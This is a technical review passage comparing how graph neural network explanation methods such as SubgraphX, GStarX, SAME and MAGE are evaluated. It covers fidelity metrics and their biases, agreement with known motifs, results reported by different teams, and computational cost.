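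To fix this, they delete a fixed number of randomly chosen edges from the explanation. If the explanation contains only the one relevant edge, deleting one edge always removes it. If it also contains nine irrelevant edges, the chance of removing the relevant one falls to one in ten, and the expected drop in output shrinks to a tenth. They make the number of deletions proportional to the average graph size in the data set, so it does not grow with the explanation.

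In a test on GSAT, a GNN that selects part of its input as its own explanation, enlarging the explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% lowered their necessity score from 54 to 34 out of 100. A measure computed by deleting each explanation edge with a fixed probability rose only from 18 to 21.

Azzolin and colleagues also prove that perfect faithfulness is a poor goal for many ordinary GNNs. If a GNN is injective, different inputs give different results, so every part of the input has some effect. The only perfectly sufficient and necessary explanation is then the whole receptive field of the target node or, in graph classification, the whole graph, regardless of what the network has learned. A useful explanation has to give up some faithfulness to be small, so a fidelity score is hard to interpret without the explanation's sparsity.

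### Graphs unlike the training data

Computing fidelity requires running the GNN on altered graphs, so the objection that the model never trained on such graphs applies here too. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of MUTAG, where the expected explanation, a nitro group, has two edges, while whole molecules have about 20.

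Errors on the graphs left after removing an explanation don't necessarily cancel out when comparing methods, because different explanations leave different kinds of graphs. Removing a compact group from the edge of a molecule leaves something like a molecule, while removing the same number of scattered atoms can leave fragments.

Zheng and colleagues propose robust fidelity, which makes smaller changes. Let $E_\alpha$ keep each edge of a subgraph with probability $\alpha$. The two measures become

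$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1}^{+} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(G) - f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(g))\bigr]$$

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2}^{-} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(G) - f(g \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus g))\bigr]$$

These measures equal the ordinary ones when $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$. When $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, the graph stays intact, so both are always 0. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, which deletes a tenth of the edges on average, and take 50 samples.

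One test of the measures started from the known motif in each data set, removed some of its edges, and added some edges from outside it. A good fidelity measure should fall as the explanation gets further from the motif, giving a rank correlation of −1 between fidelity and distance from the motif.

| Data set | GCN, ordinary fidelity | GCN, robust fidelity | GIN, ordinary fidelity | GIN, robust fidelity |
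|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Robust fidelity does much better, but the test is easier than the table suggests. Zheng and colleagues held the share of added edges fixed when computing each correlation, so the measure only had to rank six levels of damage to the motif and did not have to detect superfluous edges. They acknowledge that robust fidelity does not solve the problem of size, and that the whole graph still gets a trivially optimal score under fidelity measures.

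Gentler changes also give a weaker signal. Suppose a model outputs 1 if both nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group are present and 0 if either is missing. Ordinary fidelity is 1. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, at least one bond disappears in 19% of samples, so robust fidelity is 0.19. If either bond is enough for the model to output 1, the output changes only when both disappear, which happens in 1% of samples. Fifty samples then have only a 39% chance of including such a case, so the explanation will often score 0.

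### When explainer and metric remove nodes in the same way

SubgraphX zero-fills absent nodes to compute its scores, and Yuan and colleagues also zero-fill nodes to measure fidelity. The two calculations also share terms. A merged player's value is a weighted average of its contributions to all coalitions of the outside nodes. Its contribution to the coalition of all outside nodes is $f(G) - f(G \setminus g)$, which is fidelity. Its contribution to the empty coalition is $f(g)$ minus a constant, which rises by the same amount as inverse fidelity falls. With $r$ outside nodes, each of these two contributions has a weight of $1/(r+1)$.

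On the path, a pair has one outside player, so its merged value depends only on these two terms. For a five-atom subgraph of a 24-atom molecule, the two terms make up a tenth of the total weight if all the outside atoms are players, and more if the cutoff leaves some out. SubgraphX therefore partly optimizes the measures later used to evaluate it. EiG-Search optimizes them explicitly, since it selects the candidate with the largest difference between fidelity and inverse fidelity.

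In the simple model of the nitro group, the two oxygens have an inverse fidelity of 0 under zero-filling, the best possible for this model, but 1 under deletion. An explainer that relies on zero-filling would therefore choose the oxygens, even though they look useless under deletion.

Converting edge explanations to node explanations can introduce another bias. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer select edges, which Yuan and colleagues convert to nodes by taking both ends of each edge. Five edges in a chain cover six nodes, but five scattered edges cover ten. At a given sparsity, a method that selects scattered edges can therefore include fewer edges than one that selects connected edges.

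Every metric needs some way to remove nodes, and an explainer can reasonably be designed for a stated target. If a user wants to know how the model responds to zero-filled atoms, SubgraphX and its metric both address that question. But it is misleading to read the result as a general ranking of methods. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), which trains neural networks to explain themselves, evaluates explanations under several definitions of a missing feature because no single one fully captures a model's behaviour. Comparisons of GNN explainers could do the same by reporting fidelity under both zero-filling and deletion.

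### Whether faithfulness metrics agree

Azzolin and colleagues (2025) prove that metrics are not interchangeable. For some models and graphs, changing which alterations a metric allows can change an explanation's score by the full range of the scale. The theorem does not show that this usually happens.

In their experiment, they scored the explanations of three GNNs on synthetic graphs with two metrics. The first deleted random edges outside the explanation, while the second could also replace everything outside it with parts of another graph. On graphs like the training data, changing the metric moved GSAT from second place to first, but it led by only 84 to 82, with standard deviations of 2 and 3 points. That lead is within the noise, so we can't infer much about how often the choice of metric would reverse a clear result.

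Stronger evidence comes from explanations that researchers know to be wrong. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) study self-explaining GNNs, in which one part of the network selects a subgraph and another part predicts the label from it. In one of their data sets, the label depends on whether red or blue nodes are more common, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then select only the green node for one label and only the violet node for the other. The network is then accurate, but its explanations consist entirely of nodes that are irrelevant to the task.

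The researchers deliberately trained networks to do this, with little loss of accuracy in most cases. They then measured how many false explanations each metric rejected. A sufficiency metric rejects an explanation if altering the rest of the graph changes the predicted class. A necessity metric rejects it if altering the explanation doesn't change the predicted class. The table gives the range over three network designs. SST2P is a version of Graph-SST2 in which the false explanations are punctuation marks.

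| Metric | Red–blue graphs | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 15–27% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Inverse fidelity | 12–32% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Robust inverse fidelity | 0–11% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| EST | 48–49% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

Fidelity fails on MUTAG because the predictor uses the selected atoms as a code for the answer. Removing them changes the prediction, even though they do not show how the network reached it. Robust inverse fidelity fails on the red–blue graphs because it only deletes edges, but the label depends on node colours.

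The last row is the researchers' own metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test. It looks for the largest change in output over all graphs between the explanation and the full graph:

$$\text{EST}(g, G) = \max_{g \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\bigl(f(G), f(G')\bigr)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. Inverse fidelity tests only the smallest of these graphs. There are too many to test them all, so EST tries a limited number, 50 per explanation in this experiment, and it rejected more of the false explanations when the researchers raised the limit.

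It also matters which explanations EST accepts, because a metric could reject every false explanation by rejecting everything. GSAT's explanations for images of handwritten digits mostly picked out the digit, and EST rejected only 2% of them. EST can still reject a faithful explanation because an altered graph is unlike the training data. The researchers accept this because they consider it worse to trust a false explanation. EST also cannot detect padding in an explanation, and it gives the whole graph a perfect score.

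These results apply only indirectly to SubgraphX and GStarX, which explain a trained network from outside and cannot pass it a coded signal. But for these methods too, one kind of alteration can miss an error that another would expose. Comparing an explanation with random subgraphs of the same size is another easy safeguard. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) examined several self-explaining networks, and according to the 2025 paper by Azzolin and colleagues, the predictors seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

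### Agreement with a human answer

Ground-truth accuracy measures how well an explanation matches the parts of the graph that people consider correct, such as a planted motif. Lukas Faber and colleagues argued in 2021 that this can be the wrong comparison, because a GNN may not rely on the same evidence as the people who built the data set.

In BA-2Motifs, for example, a GNN might recognize a house by the two corners where the roof meets the walls, since each has three edges within the motif and no node in the ring motif does. A faithful explanation would then contain only two of the house's five nodes, and an accuracy test would count the other three as missing. This may be why GraphSVX matched the motifs less well when it used nearly all masks.

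An explanation can also match the human explanation without being faithful. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) trained self-explaining networks to produce explanations very close to the human ones while relying on features those explanations left out.

An advantage of ground-truth accuracy over fidelity is that computing it requires no altered graphs. On synthetic data, the designers also know that nothing outside the motif determines the label, so if a GNN is nearly always right, an explanation that lies entirely in the random base is probably wrong. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable check for gross errors, but a poor way to choose between two explanations that each cover part of the motif.

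The distinction also affects the evidence for robust fidelity, since Zheng and colleagues used the planted motifs as their standard. On Tree-Grid, explanations of the GIN did better on every fidelity measure when they had lost more of the motif. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalizes poorly on this task. If so, it may not rely on the whole motif, and the fidelity measures could be right about the model and the supposed ground truth wrong.

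## How the methods compare on fidelity

Most published comparisons come from researchers who had just developed one of the methods, and in each of these the new method performs best overall. The results are most useful where separate teams agree or where an experiment changes only one part of a method.

Three baselines from outside game theory appear repeatedly. GNNExplainer learns a mask of edge weights for each prediction. PGExplainer trains a small network on the whole data set to predict which edges matter. Grad-CAM, originally built for image classifiers, scores nodes using the gradients of the output, so it needs access to the GNN's internals.

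### SubgraphX against learned masks

Yuan and colleagues ran six experiments with three-layer GNNs and compared methods at similar levels of sparsity.

| Data set | GNN | Test accuracy of the GNN | Highest fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | GCN | 92% | SubgraphX |
| MUTAG | GIN | 100% | SubgraphX |
| BBBP | GCN | 86% | SubgraphX |
| Graph-SST2 | GAT | 88% | SubgraphX |
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | 99% | SubgraphX |
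| BA-Shapes | GCN | 96% | PGExplainer, by a small margin |

On 50 BBBP molecules, SubgraphX had a fidelity of 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. Yuan and colleagues call this "300% higher", but it is about three times as high, or 200% higher. SubgraphX's score also depends on the settings. In a second test on 50 BBBP molecules of the same average size, it scored 0.66 with the same pruning strategy. The second test allowed explanations of up to 14 atoms, and the gap may be due to a different size limit in the first.

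Other teams also found that SubgraphX beats the two mask methods. Mahlau, Kayser and Berg (2023), in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, wrote their own implementation and repeated some of the experiments on a smaller scale. SubgraphX again did better than GNNExplainer on MUTAG, and also on the Karate Club network, a small social network that the original experiments did not include.

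Ye and colleagues compared the methods on six data sets while testing SAME, and SubgraphX had higher fidelity than both mask methods on all six. On BA-Shapes, the one exception in the original experiments, SubgraphX scored 0.181 and PGExplainer scored 0.135. SubgraphX's lead over GNNExplainer was much larger on BBBP (0.433 to 0.148) than on BA-2Motifs (0.493 to 0.442).

In the GStarX experiments, GNNExplainer averaged an H-Fidelity of 0.484 and PGExplainer averaged 0.493. An empty explanation scores 0.5 on this measure, higher than either method, so outperforming these two baselines shows little.

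Grad-CAM is a harder baseline to beat, and Yuan and colleagues did not include it. On Graph-SST2, Ye and colleagues measured nearly the same fidelity for Grad-CAM (0.257) and SubgraphX (0.262). Bui and colleagues, who developed MAGE, found Grad-CAM ahead of SubgraphX on both of their sentiment data sets (0.253 against 0.225, and 0.363 against 0.320). On molecules, SubgraphX did much better than Grad-CAM, with 0.433 against 0.226 on BBBP and 0.379 against 0.261 on MUTAG. The evidence therefore supports SubgraphX over learned edge masks in general, but over gradient methods mainly for molecules.

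OrphicX learns causal factors with a generative model. Ye and colleagues found that it beat SubgraphX on Graph-SST2 when the GNN was a GAT (0.071 against 0.060) or a GIN (0.258 against 0.222).

### SubgraphX against GStarX

Zhang and colleagues compared GStarX with five other explainers on six data sets, using three-layer GCNs. One data set, Twitter, contains 6,940 short texts that a parser turned into graphs, as in Graph-SST2. GStarX had a higher H-Fidelity than SubgraphX on four of the six data sets, and averaged 0.5732 compared with SubgraphX's 0.5569. Ye and colleagues later measured H-Fidelity for both methods on four of the same data sets.

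| Data set | Test graphs in 2022 | SubgraphX, 2022 | GStarX, 2022 | SubgraphX, 2023 | GStarX, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 100 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.548 | 0.506 |
| BBBP | 200 | 0.561 | 0.523 | 0.560 | 0.510 |
| Graph-SST2 | 1,821 | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.528 | 0.533 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.525 | 0.617 | 0.552 | 0.599 |
| BACE | 152 | 0.552 | 0.593 | – | – |
| Twitter | 692 | 0.549 | 0.572 | – | – |

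The two teams agree on which method is better on each of the four data sets they both used. Their agreement is meaningful because they trained their own GNNs and summarized the scores differently. Zhang and colleagues reported the best of eight sparsity levels, while Ye and colleagues reported averages with standard deviations. SubgraphX seems better on BBBP and BA-2Motifs, and GStarX on MUTAG. The difference on Graph-SST2 is too small to matter.

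GStarX's higher average comes almost entirely from MUTAG. Over the other five data sets, GStarX averages 0.5644 and SubgraphX 0.5632. MUTAG also had by far the smallest test set, with 20 molecules, of which the GCN classified 17 correctly. A few unusual molecules could therefore change the MUTAG average considerably, although the 2023 results make it unlikely that GStarX's lead there is pure chance. Zhang and colleagues also tested a GIN on MUTAG, and GStarX again scored higher than SubgraphX, 0.606 to 0.526.

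GraphSVX, which uses ordinary Shapley values, averaged 0.511 in the 2022 comparison, well below both. This average may understate how good the method is, because GraphSVX tends to return very small explanations on some data sets, so Zhang and colleagues had to test it mostly at high sparsity. With the GIN on MUTAG, it scored 0.559 and beat SubgraphX.

### The molecule explained by its oxygens

The MUTAG molecule for which GStarX selected only the oxygens of the nitro groups helps to explain why the method does well on this data set. Keeping just those oxygens raised the probability of "mutagenic" by 0.234 above its value for the whole molecule, while keeping the complete nitro groups raised it by 0.143. The oxygens also scored better on fidelity and H-Fidelity.

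Zhang and colleagues conclude that this GNN needs only the oxygens to classify a molecule as mutagenic. Mean pooling may also explain the result. Their GCN for MUTAG averages over atoms, so deleting neutral atoms can by itself raise the output. Suppose each oxygen contributes 1 to the average and every other atom contributes 0. Nitrobenzene, with two oxygens among nine atoms, then has an average of 0.22, compared with 0.67 for the nitro group alone and 1 for the oxygens alone. Removing the nitrogen from the nitro group raises the average even though the nitrogen's contribution is zero, not negative.

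This effect would occur only if the test deletes the other atoms, as GStarX does when it computes coalition values. With zero-filling, the removed atoms would still count in the average. Mean pooling also can't be the whole explanation, because GStarX kept its lead on a GIN that uses maximum pooling.

Removing the oxygens lowered the prediction more than removing the whole nitro groups did, which is odd because the second removal takes away more of the supposed evidence. A nitrogen without its oxygens may count against "mutagenic" in this model, or the GNN may respond unpredictably to such a nitrogen because every molecule in MUTAG is a nitro compound. In either case, the result describes how one GNN responds to damaged molecules and does not show that the nitrogen is irrelevant to mutagenicity.

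The example is also weak evidence on whether the Hamiache-Navarro value is better than the Shapley value. SubgraphX returns one connected piece, so it cannot select two oxygens without the nitrogen between them, whatever their scores. Zhang and colleagues note that it found only one of the nitro groups for this reason. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer select edges, so they cannot return isolated oxygens either. A fairer comparison of the two values would use each to select single nodes, with the same sampling and the same way of removing nodes.

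### When necessity and sufficiency favour different methods

SubgraphX and GStarX differ greatly in a way that H-Fidelity doesn't show. Ye and colleagues also reported fidelity and inverse fidelity separately, with fidelity averaged over sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.8. Their data sets included Graph-SST5, which has five sentiment classes instead of two. In the table, higher fidelity and lower inverse fidelity are better.

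| Data set | Fidelity: SubgraphX | GStarX | SAME | Inverse fidelity: SubgraphX | GStarX | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.433 | 0.117 | 0.489 | −0.010 | 0.061 | 0.007 |
| MUTAG | 0.379 | 0.656 | 0.702 | −0.053 | −0.124 | −0.095 |
| Graph-SST2 | 0.262 | 0.183 | 0.373 | −0.008 | −0.072 | −0.058 |
| Graph-SST5 | 0.283 | 0.186 | 0.393 | −0.022 | −0.140 | −0.039 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.493 | 0.476 | 0.549 | 0.094 | 0.413 | 0.143 |

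SubgraphX has higher fidelity than GStarX on every data set except MUTAG, but GStarX has better inverse fidelity on the two sentence data sets. On those two, removing the words SubgraphX chose weakens the prediction more, while the words GStarX chose better support the prediction by themselves.

This may reflect how GStarX computes its scores. For longer sentences, it averages over fragments of at most nine words, so it favours words that have a strong effect when few others are present, which is also the situation inverse fidelity tests. SubgraphX also measures what a group adds when many other words are present, which is closer to what fidelity tests. This is at best part of the reason, because GStarX is worse on both measures on BBBP and BA-2Motifs.

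SAME has the highest fidelity on all five data sets and on BA-Shapes, but it never has the best inverse fidelity. On BA-Shapes, its inverse fidelity is the worst of the methods tested. Its lead over GStarX on MUTAG is uncertain, because the gap is 0.046 and the two scores have standard deviations of 0.125 and 0.096.

Ye and colleagues report that SAME improved H-Fidelity by an average of 1.92% on graph classification. For Graph-SST2, they report a 1.31% improvement by comparing SAME's score of 0.540 with GStarX's 0.533. But Grad-CAM scored 0.538 on that data set, so the improvement over the best earlier method was only about 0.4%. With this correction, the average improvement is 1.7%. SAME is slightly better than its predecessors on H-Fidelity, whereas its fidelity scores suggest a gain of up to 42%.

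### Rankings that change between teams

Bui and colleagues also measured fidelity for GCNs on Graph-SST2 and Twitter. In their results, SubgraphX, GStarX and SAME rank in a different order than in those of Ye and colleagues.

| Data set and year of test | SubgraphX | GStarX | SAME | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-SST2, 2023 | 0.262 | 0.183 | 0.373 | – |
| Graph-SST2, 2024 | 0.225 | 0.273 | 0.216 | 0.337 |
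| Twitter, 2023 | 0.290 | 0.250 | 0.313 | – |
| Twitter, 2024 | 0.320 | 0.425 | 0.397 | 0.471 |

SubgraphX beat GStarX on both data sets in 2023 and lost to it on both in 2024. SAME fell from first to last on Graph-SST2. In each year, the highest-scoring method came from the team that ran the test.

Several differences between the tests could explain why the results differ. The 2023 scores for Graph-SST2 are averages over explanations of different sizes, while Bui and colleagues always kept 30% of the words. Each team also trained its own GCNs, and two GCNs with similar accuracy can rely on different words. Finally, Ye and colleagues chose the piece size in SAME separately for each data set, and other researchers, who know the method less well, may not have found equally good settings.

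The type of GNN can also change which method ranks higher within a single study. Ye and colleagues found that SubgraphX had higher fidelity than GStarX on Graph-SST2 and Graph-SST5 with a GCN, but lower fidelity on both datasets with a GAT or a GIN.

| GNN | Data set | SubgraphX | GStarX | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Graph-SST2 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.142 |
| GAT | Graph-SST5 | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.222 |
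| GIN | Graph-SST2 | 0.222 | 0.274 | 0.400 |
| GIN | Graph-SST5 | 0.254 | 0.263 | 0.264 |

The ranking of methods also depends on the fidelity measure. Bui and colleagues reported both ordinary and robust fidelity. On Graph-SST2, GStarX scores higher than Grad-CAM on ordinary fidelity (0.273 to 0.253) but lower on robust fidelity (0.161 to 0.169). The same reversal occurs on Twitter, where GStarX leads SAME on ordinary fidelity (0.425 to 0.397) but trails it on robust fidelity (0.276 to 0.293). MAGE scores highest on both measures on both data sets, which makes its lead more convincing than one that depends on a single measure.

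The fidelity ranking of SubgraphX, GStarX and SAME is not stable on sentiment data. Anyone choosing among them should test them on the model they want to explain, at the explanation size readers will see.

Results for edge-based methods are even harder to combine with these. Lu and colleagues report that EiG-Search outperformed the leading baselines on seven data sets, but they compute fidelity by removing edges. Suppose the explanation for nitrobenzene is the two bonds between nitrogen and oxygen. Removing those bonds also removes the oxygens, which have no other bonds, but leaves the nitrogen attached to the ring. Removing the explanation's nodes would take away the nitrogen too. The two procedures leave different molecules, so their fidelity scores are not comparable. Lu and colleagues prefer removing edges because removing nodes can leave edges with a missing end, which may make a GNN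 behave unexpectedly.

Explanation size also makes the methods hard to compare. Most comparisons fix the sparsity in advance, which removes one of EiG-Search's intended advantages. But if sparsity varies, it is harder to tell whether a higher score comes from better choices of what to include or from larger explanations. GNNShap's results are best compared with those of other edge-based methods for node classification.

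### Finding known motifs

Bui and colleagues also tested how well each method recovers a known answer. They used eight data sets, with GCNs for the four whose graphs contain one motif and GINs for the four whose graphs can contain several. Five were synthetic, with planted houses, grids or other shapes. The other three were Mutagenicity, where the answer is the NO₂ and NH₂ groups; Benzene, where the answer is the benzene rings; and MNIST75SP, which represents images of handwritten digits as graphs.

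For single motifs, the table gives the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the selected nodes and the motif. A perfect match scores 1. For multiple motifs, it gives the adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how well a method separates the motifs. AMI is 1 for a perfect separation and about 0 for chance.

| Data set | Measure | Grad-CAM | SubgraphX | GStarX | SAME | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
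| BA-2Motifs | F1 | 0.634 | 0.620 | 0.180 | 0.630 | 0.858 |
| BA-HouseGrid | F1 | 0.459 | 0.480 | 0.267 | 0.474 | 0.832 |
| SPMotif | F1 | 0.491 | 0.542 | 0.203 | 0.410 | 0.547 |
| MNIST75SP | F1 | 0.193 | 0.170 | 0.280 | 0.272 | 0.634 |
| BA-HouseAndGrid | AMI | 0.825 | 0.494 | 0.203 | 0.497 | 0.998 |
| BA-HouseOrGrid | AMI | 0.931 | 0.526 | 0.130 | 0.606 | 0.998 |
| Mutagenicity | AMI | −0.001 | 0.595 | −0.018 | 0.480 | 1.000 |
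| Benzene | AMI | 0.789 | 0.731 | 0.122 | 0.617 | 0.917 |

MAGE has the best score in every row, although its lead on SPMotif is negligible. SubgraphX beats GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on all of these data sets except MNIST75SP, so its advantage over those two holds for accuracy as well as fidelity. Grad-CAM again does surprisingly well, and beats SubgraphX on five of the eight data sets. But it fails completely on Mutagenicity, so good results on some data sets don't guarantee good results on others.

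The test suits MAGE better than most practical tasks would. Bui and colleagues set the number of nodes and motifs to the correct values, which a user would not know. MAGE can use both numbers, whereas SubgraphX always returns one connected piece. The four data sets with multiple motifs therefore partly measure whether a method can return several pieces.

GStarX does badly nearly everywhere. On BA-2Motifs, it scored an F1 of 0.18, below the average of 0.2 expected from choosing five of a graph's 25 nodes at random. This low score is hard to attribute to the GNN relying on something other than the planted motif, because Ye and colleagues found a related failure without using the motif as a standard. In their test on BA-2Motifs, keeping only the nodes that GStarX chose lowered the GCN's predicted probability by 0.413, compared with 0.094 for SubgraphX.

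A likely cause is the sampling step. A GNN may need most of the motif to distinguish a house from a ring, but many of the small fragments GStarX samples would contain only part of it. The GNN's output for such a fragment is weak evidence of which motif it came from. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless measured a fairly high H-Fidelity of 0.582 for GStarX on BA-2Motifs. They took the best result from eight sparsity levels, and a larger explanation would have been more likely to include the motif.

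The score of −0.018 on Mutagenicity needs a different explanation. If GStarX selects the oxygens of a nitro group without the nitrogen, as it did for the MUTAG molecule, the result is two isolated atoms instead of one motif. AMI would count the group as split, even if the GNN depends mainly on the oxygens. A low score on this data set could therefore come from selecting disconnected atoms as much as from selecting the wrong ones.

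### Changing one part at a time

GStarX and SubgraphX use different game values and players, remove nodes in different ways, and differ in whether the explanation has to be connected, so a difference in their fidelity can come from any of these. Experiments that change only one part of a method are more informative. For example, Akkas ran GNNShap's and GraphSVX's samplers inside the same code.

Bui and colleagues tested how the choice of value affects results by running MAGE with the Shapley-Taylor index in place of the Myerson-Taylor index. They also ran both versions with and without the rule that each motif must be connected. The table gives F1 scores.

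| Pair scores | Connected motifs required | BA-2Motifs | BA-HouseGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | no | 0.699 | 0.634 |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | 0.709 | 0.636 |
| Myerson-Taylor | no | 0.854 | 0.819 |
| Myerson-Taylor | yes | 0.858 | 0.832 |

Switching to the Myerson-Taylor index raised F1 by 0.15 to 0.20, while requiring connected motifs added at most 0.013. This is the best evidence that a value based on the graph's connections can improve explanations, stronger than the results for GStarX. But it comes from two synthetic data sets where the right answers are compact shapes, which a value that favours connected groups should be good at finding. It also supports only the Myerson value and its relatives, not the HN value. The same switch could make less difference on molecules or text.

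Ye and colleagues tested SAME on 30 sentences from Graph-SST5, varying the size and number of the pieces it could combine into an explanation. With pieces of up to three words, fidelity rose from 0.294 when SAME could use only the best piece to 0.364 when it could combine the best seven. Some of this gain may come from longer explanations, since a single piece has at most three words. With seven pieces available, grouping neighbouring words into pieces of up to five words lowered fidelity by about 9%, from 0.394 with single words to 0.359.

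To test the score used in the search, Yuan and colleagues compared SubgraphX with a baseline, MCTS_GNN, which runs the same tree search but scores each subgraph by the GNN's output for that subgraph alone. SubgraphX had higher fidelity in five of the six experiments, so using the merged player's Shapley value seems to help. However, the choice of measure favours SubgraphX. MCTS_GNN looks for subgraphs that support the prediction by themselves, so it might have beaten SubgraphX on inverse fidelity, which Yuan and colleagues did not report.

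On BBBP, fidelity was 0.55 with SubgraphX's cutoff on distant nodes and 0.53 without it, and it fell from 0.66 to 0.61 when the search pruned high-degree nodes first. Both effects are small compared with the gap between SubgraphX and the mask methods. Mahlau and colleagues found that the numbers of search iterations and sampled coalitions mattered most among the settings they varied, and that increasing either improved the results.

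Mahlau and colleagues then significantly increased the fidelity of the explanations by replacing the Shapley score with fidelity and starting the search from a greedy solution. The increase is unsurprising because the search was now optimizing the measure used to judge it, but it means that high fidelity does not require the Shapley value. Any argument for the Shapley value has to be based on what fidelity misses, such as redundant evidence. For example, when either of two nitro groups is enough for the prediction, each has a fidelity of 0 but a merged value of 3/4.

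## What the explanations cost to compute

Most of the methods above spend much of their time running the GNN on altered graphs, so the number of model calls is a useful first measure of how much computation they need. Unlike running time, it does not depend on the computer. However, a method that makes fewer calls can still take longer, because some methods do a lot of other work between calls and because a GPU can process many calls at once.

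### Model calls for a 25-atom molecule

One SubgraphX score takes 200 calls to the model, two for each of 100 sampled coalitions. Each step of the search scores up to 12 children, which takes up to 2,400 calls. The search makes 20 passes from the whole molecule down to a leaf.

The total also depends on the leaf size, which Yuan and colleagues do not state. Suppose the search stops at five atoms and each step removes one atom, so that a pass has 20 steps. The first 14 steps have 12 children each. The last six have between 11 and 6, because fewer atoms remain. A pass then scores 219 subgraphs, which gives an upper bound of

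$$20 \times 219 \times 200 = 876{,}000 \text{ calls}$$

With leaves of 14 atoms, the bound would be 528,000.

Storing scores reduces the total number of calls, because every pass starts from the same molecule and different orders of removal often lead to the same subgraph. Reusing just the scores of the root's children saves 45,600 calls. If all 20 passes followed the same route, only the first would need any calls, and the total would be 43,800. A pass is also shorter when removing an atom splits the molecule, because the search keeps only the largest piece.

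GStarX draws as many samples as the molecule has atoms and runs the GNN on every coalition within each sample. Ten-atom samples would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ coalitions each, so a 25-atom molecule would need 25,600 calls. Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode allows at most nine atoms per sample, which halves the maximum to 12,800. Each call also takes less computation than in SubgraphX, because GStarX deletes the absent atoms while SubgraphX runs the GNN on all 25 atoms.

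Many of GStarX's GNN calls are unnecessary. The surplus rule uses only the values of connected coalitions, but the pseudocode also runs the GNN on disconnected ones. For a sample shaped like nitrobenzene, evaluating 101 of the 511 non-empty coalitions would be enough.

For methods based on regression, the user sets the number of calls directly. Each mask takes one call and helps estimate every player's score. The explainer EdgeSHAPer estimates each edge's Shapley value separately, using two calls per sample, so 100 samples for each of 26 bonds take 5,200 calls.

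| Method | Model calls for 25 atoms |
|---|---|
| SubgraphX, no stored scores | up to 876,000 |
| SubgraphX, a single pass | up to 43,800 |
| GStarX | up to 12,800 |
| Regression with GraphSVX's sampler | 1,000 in the tests by Akkas |
| Regression with GNNShap's sampler | 10,000 to 50,000 in the same tests |
| Every coalition | 33,554,432 |

### Measured times on molecules

Two teams each used one Nvidia V100 GPU to time explainers on 50 BBBP molecules. The table gives the average number of seconds per molecule, with any training time in brackets.

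| Method | Yuan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.02 (362) | 0.03 (720) |
| OrphicX | – | 0.15 (915) |
| GraphSVX | – | 3.06 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 11.92 |
| GStarX | – | 31.24 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 75.96 |

The two running times for SubgraphX are close, as expected, since both tests used the same type of GPU and code from the same library. SubgraphX took 4.8 times as long as GNNExplainer in the first test and 6.4 times as long in the second. Mahlau and colleagues, who wrote their own implementation, found that it took about seven times as long.

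PGExplainer's training time matters only when there are few graphs to explain. In the first test, training took as long as explaining about five molecules with SubgraphX or 22 with GNNExplainer. Once trained, PGExplainer takes almost no time to explain each graph, although its explanations had much lower fidelity than SubgraphX's.

At a minute per graph, explaining a large test set takes a long time. Zhang and colleagues tested a GAT on only 30 sentences from Graph-SST2 because some of the other explainers needed more than 24 hours for the full test set of 1,821.

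SubgraphX is slower on node classification in larger networks. Akkas ran it on 15 papers from the Cora citation network, each with fewer than 50 edges in its receptive field, and it took more than 6,000 seconds, or about 400 seconds per paper. Akkas left the method out of the comparison.

### How much the cutoff and the pruning order save

Yuan and colleagues also timed two versions of SubgraphX without some of its shortcuts. Adding up all the coalitions of nearby atoms instead of sampling them took more than 10 hours. Sampling from all the atoms, without the cutoff at three steps, took 865.4 seconds. They conclude that the cutoff makes SubgraphX 11 times faster.

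Most of that speed-up comes from using fewer samples. The version without the cutoff used 1,000 samples per subgraph, while SubgraphX used 100. If time is proportional to the number of samples, the version without the cutoff would have taken about 87 seconds with 100 samples, only 11% more than SubgraphX. A small difference makes sense, because each sample takes two runs of the GNN on the whole molecule whether or not distant atoms are players.

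Yuan and colleagues used more samples because there were more atoms to sample from. However, the error of an average depends on the number of samples and how much the contributions vary, and adding atoms does not necessarily make the contributions vary more. Using ten times as many samples also did not improve fidelity. Testing both versions with 100 samples would have shown how much computation the cutoff saves.

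The order of pruning makes a larger difference. These results are again for BBBP molecules, with 100 samples per subgraph.

| Atoms removed first | Seconds per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| those with the fewest bonds (Low2high) | 107.24 | 0.661 |
| those with the most bonds (High2low) | 21.52 | 0.610 |

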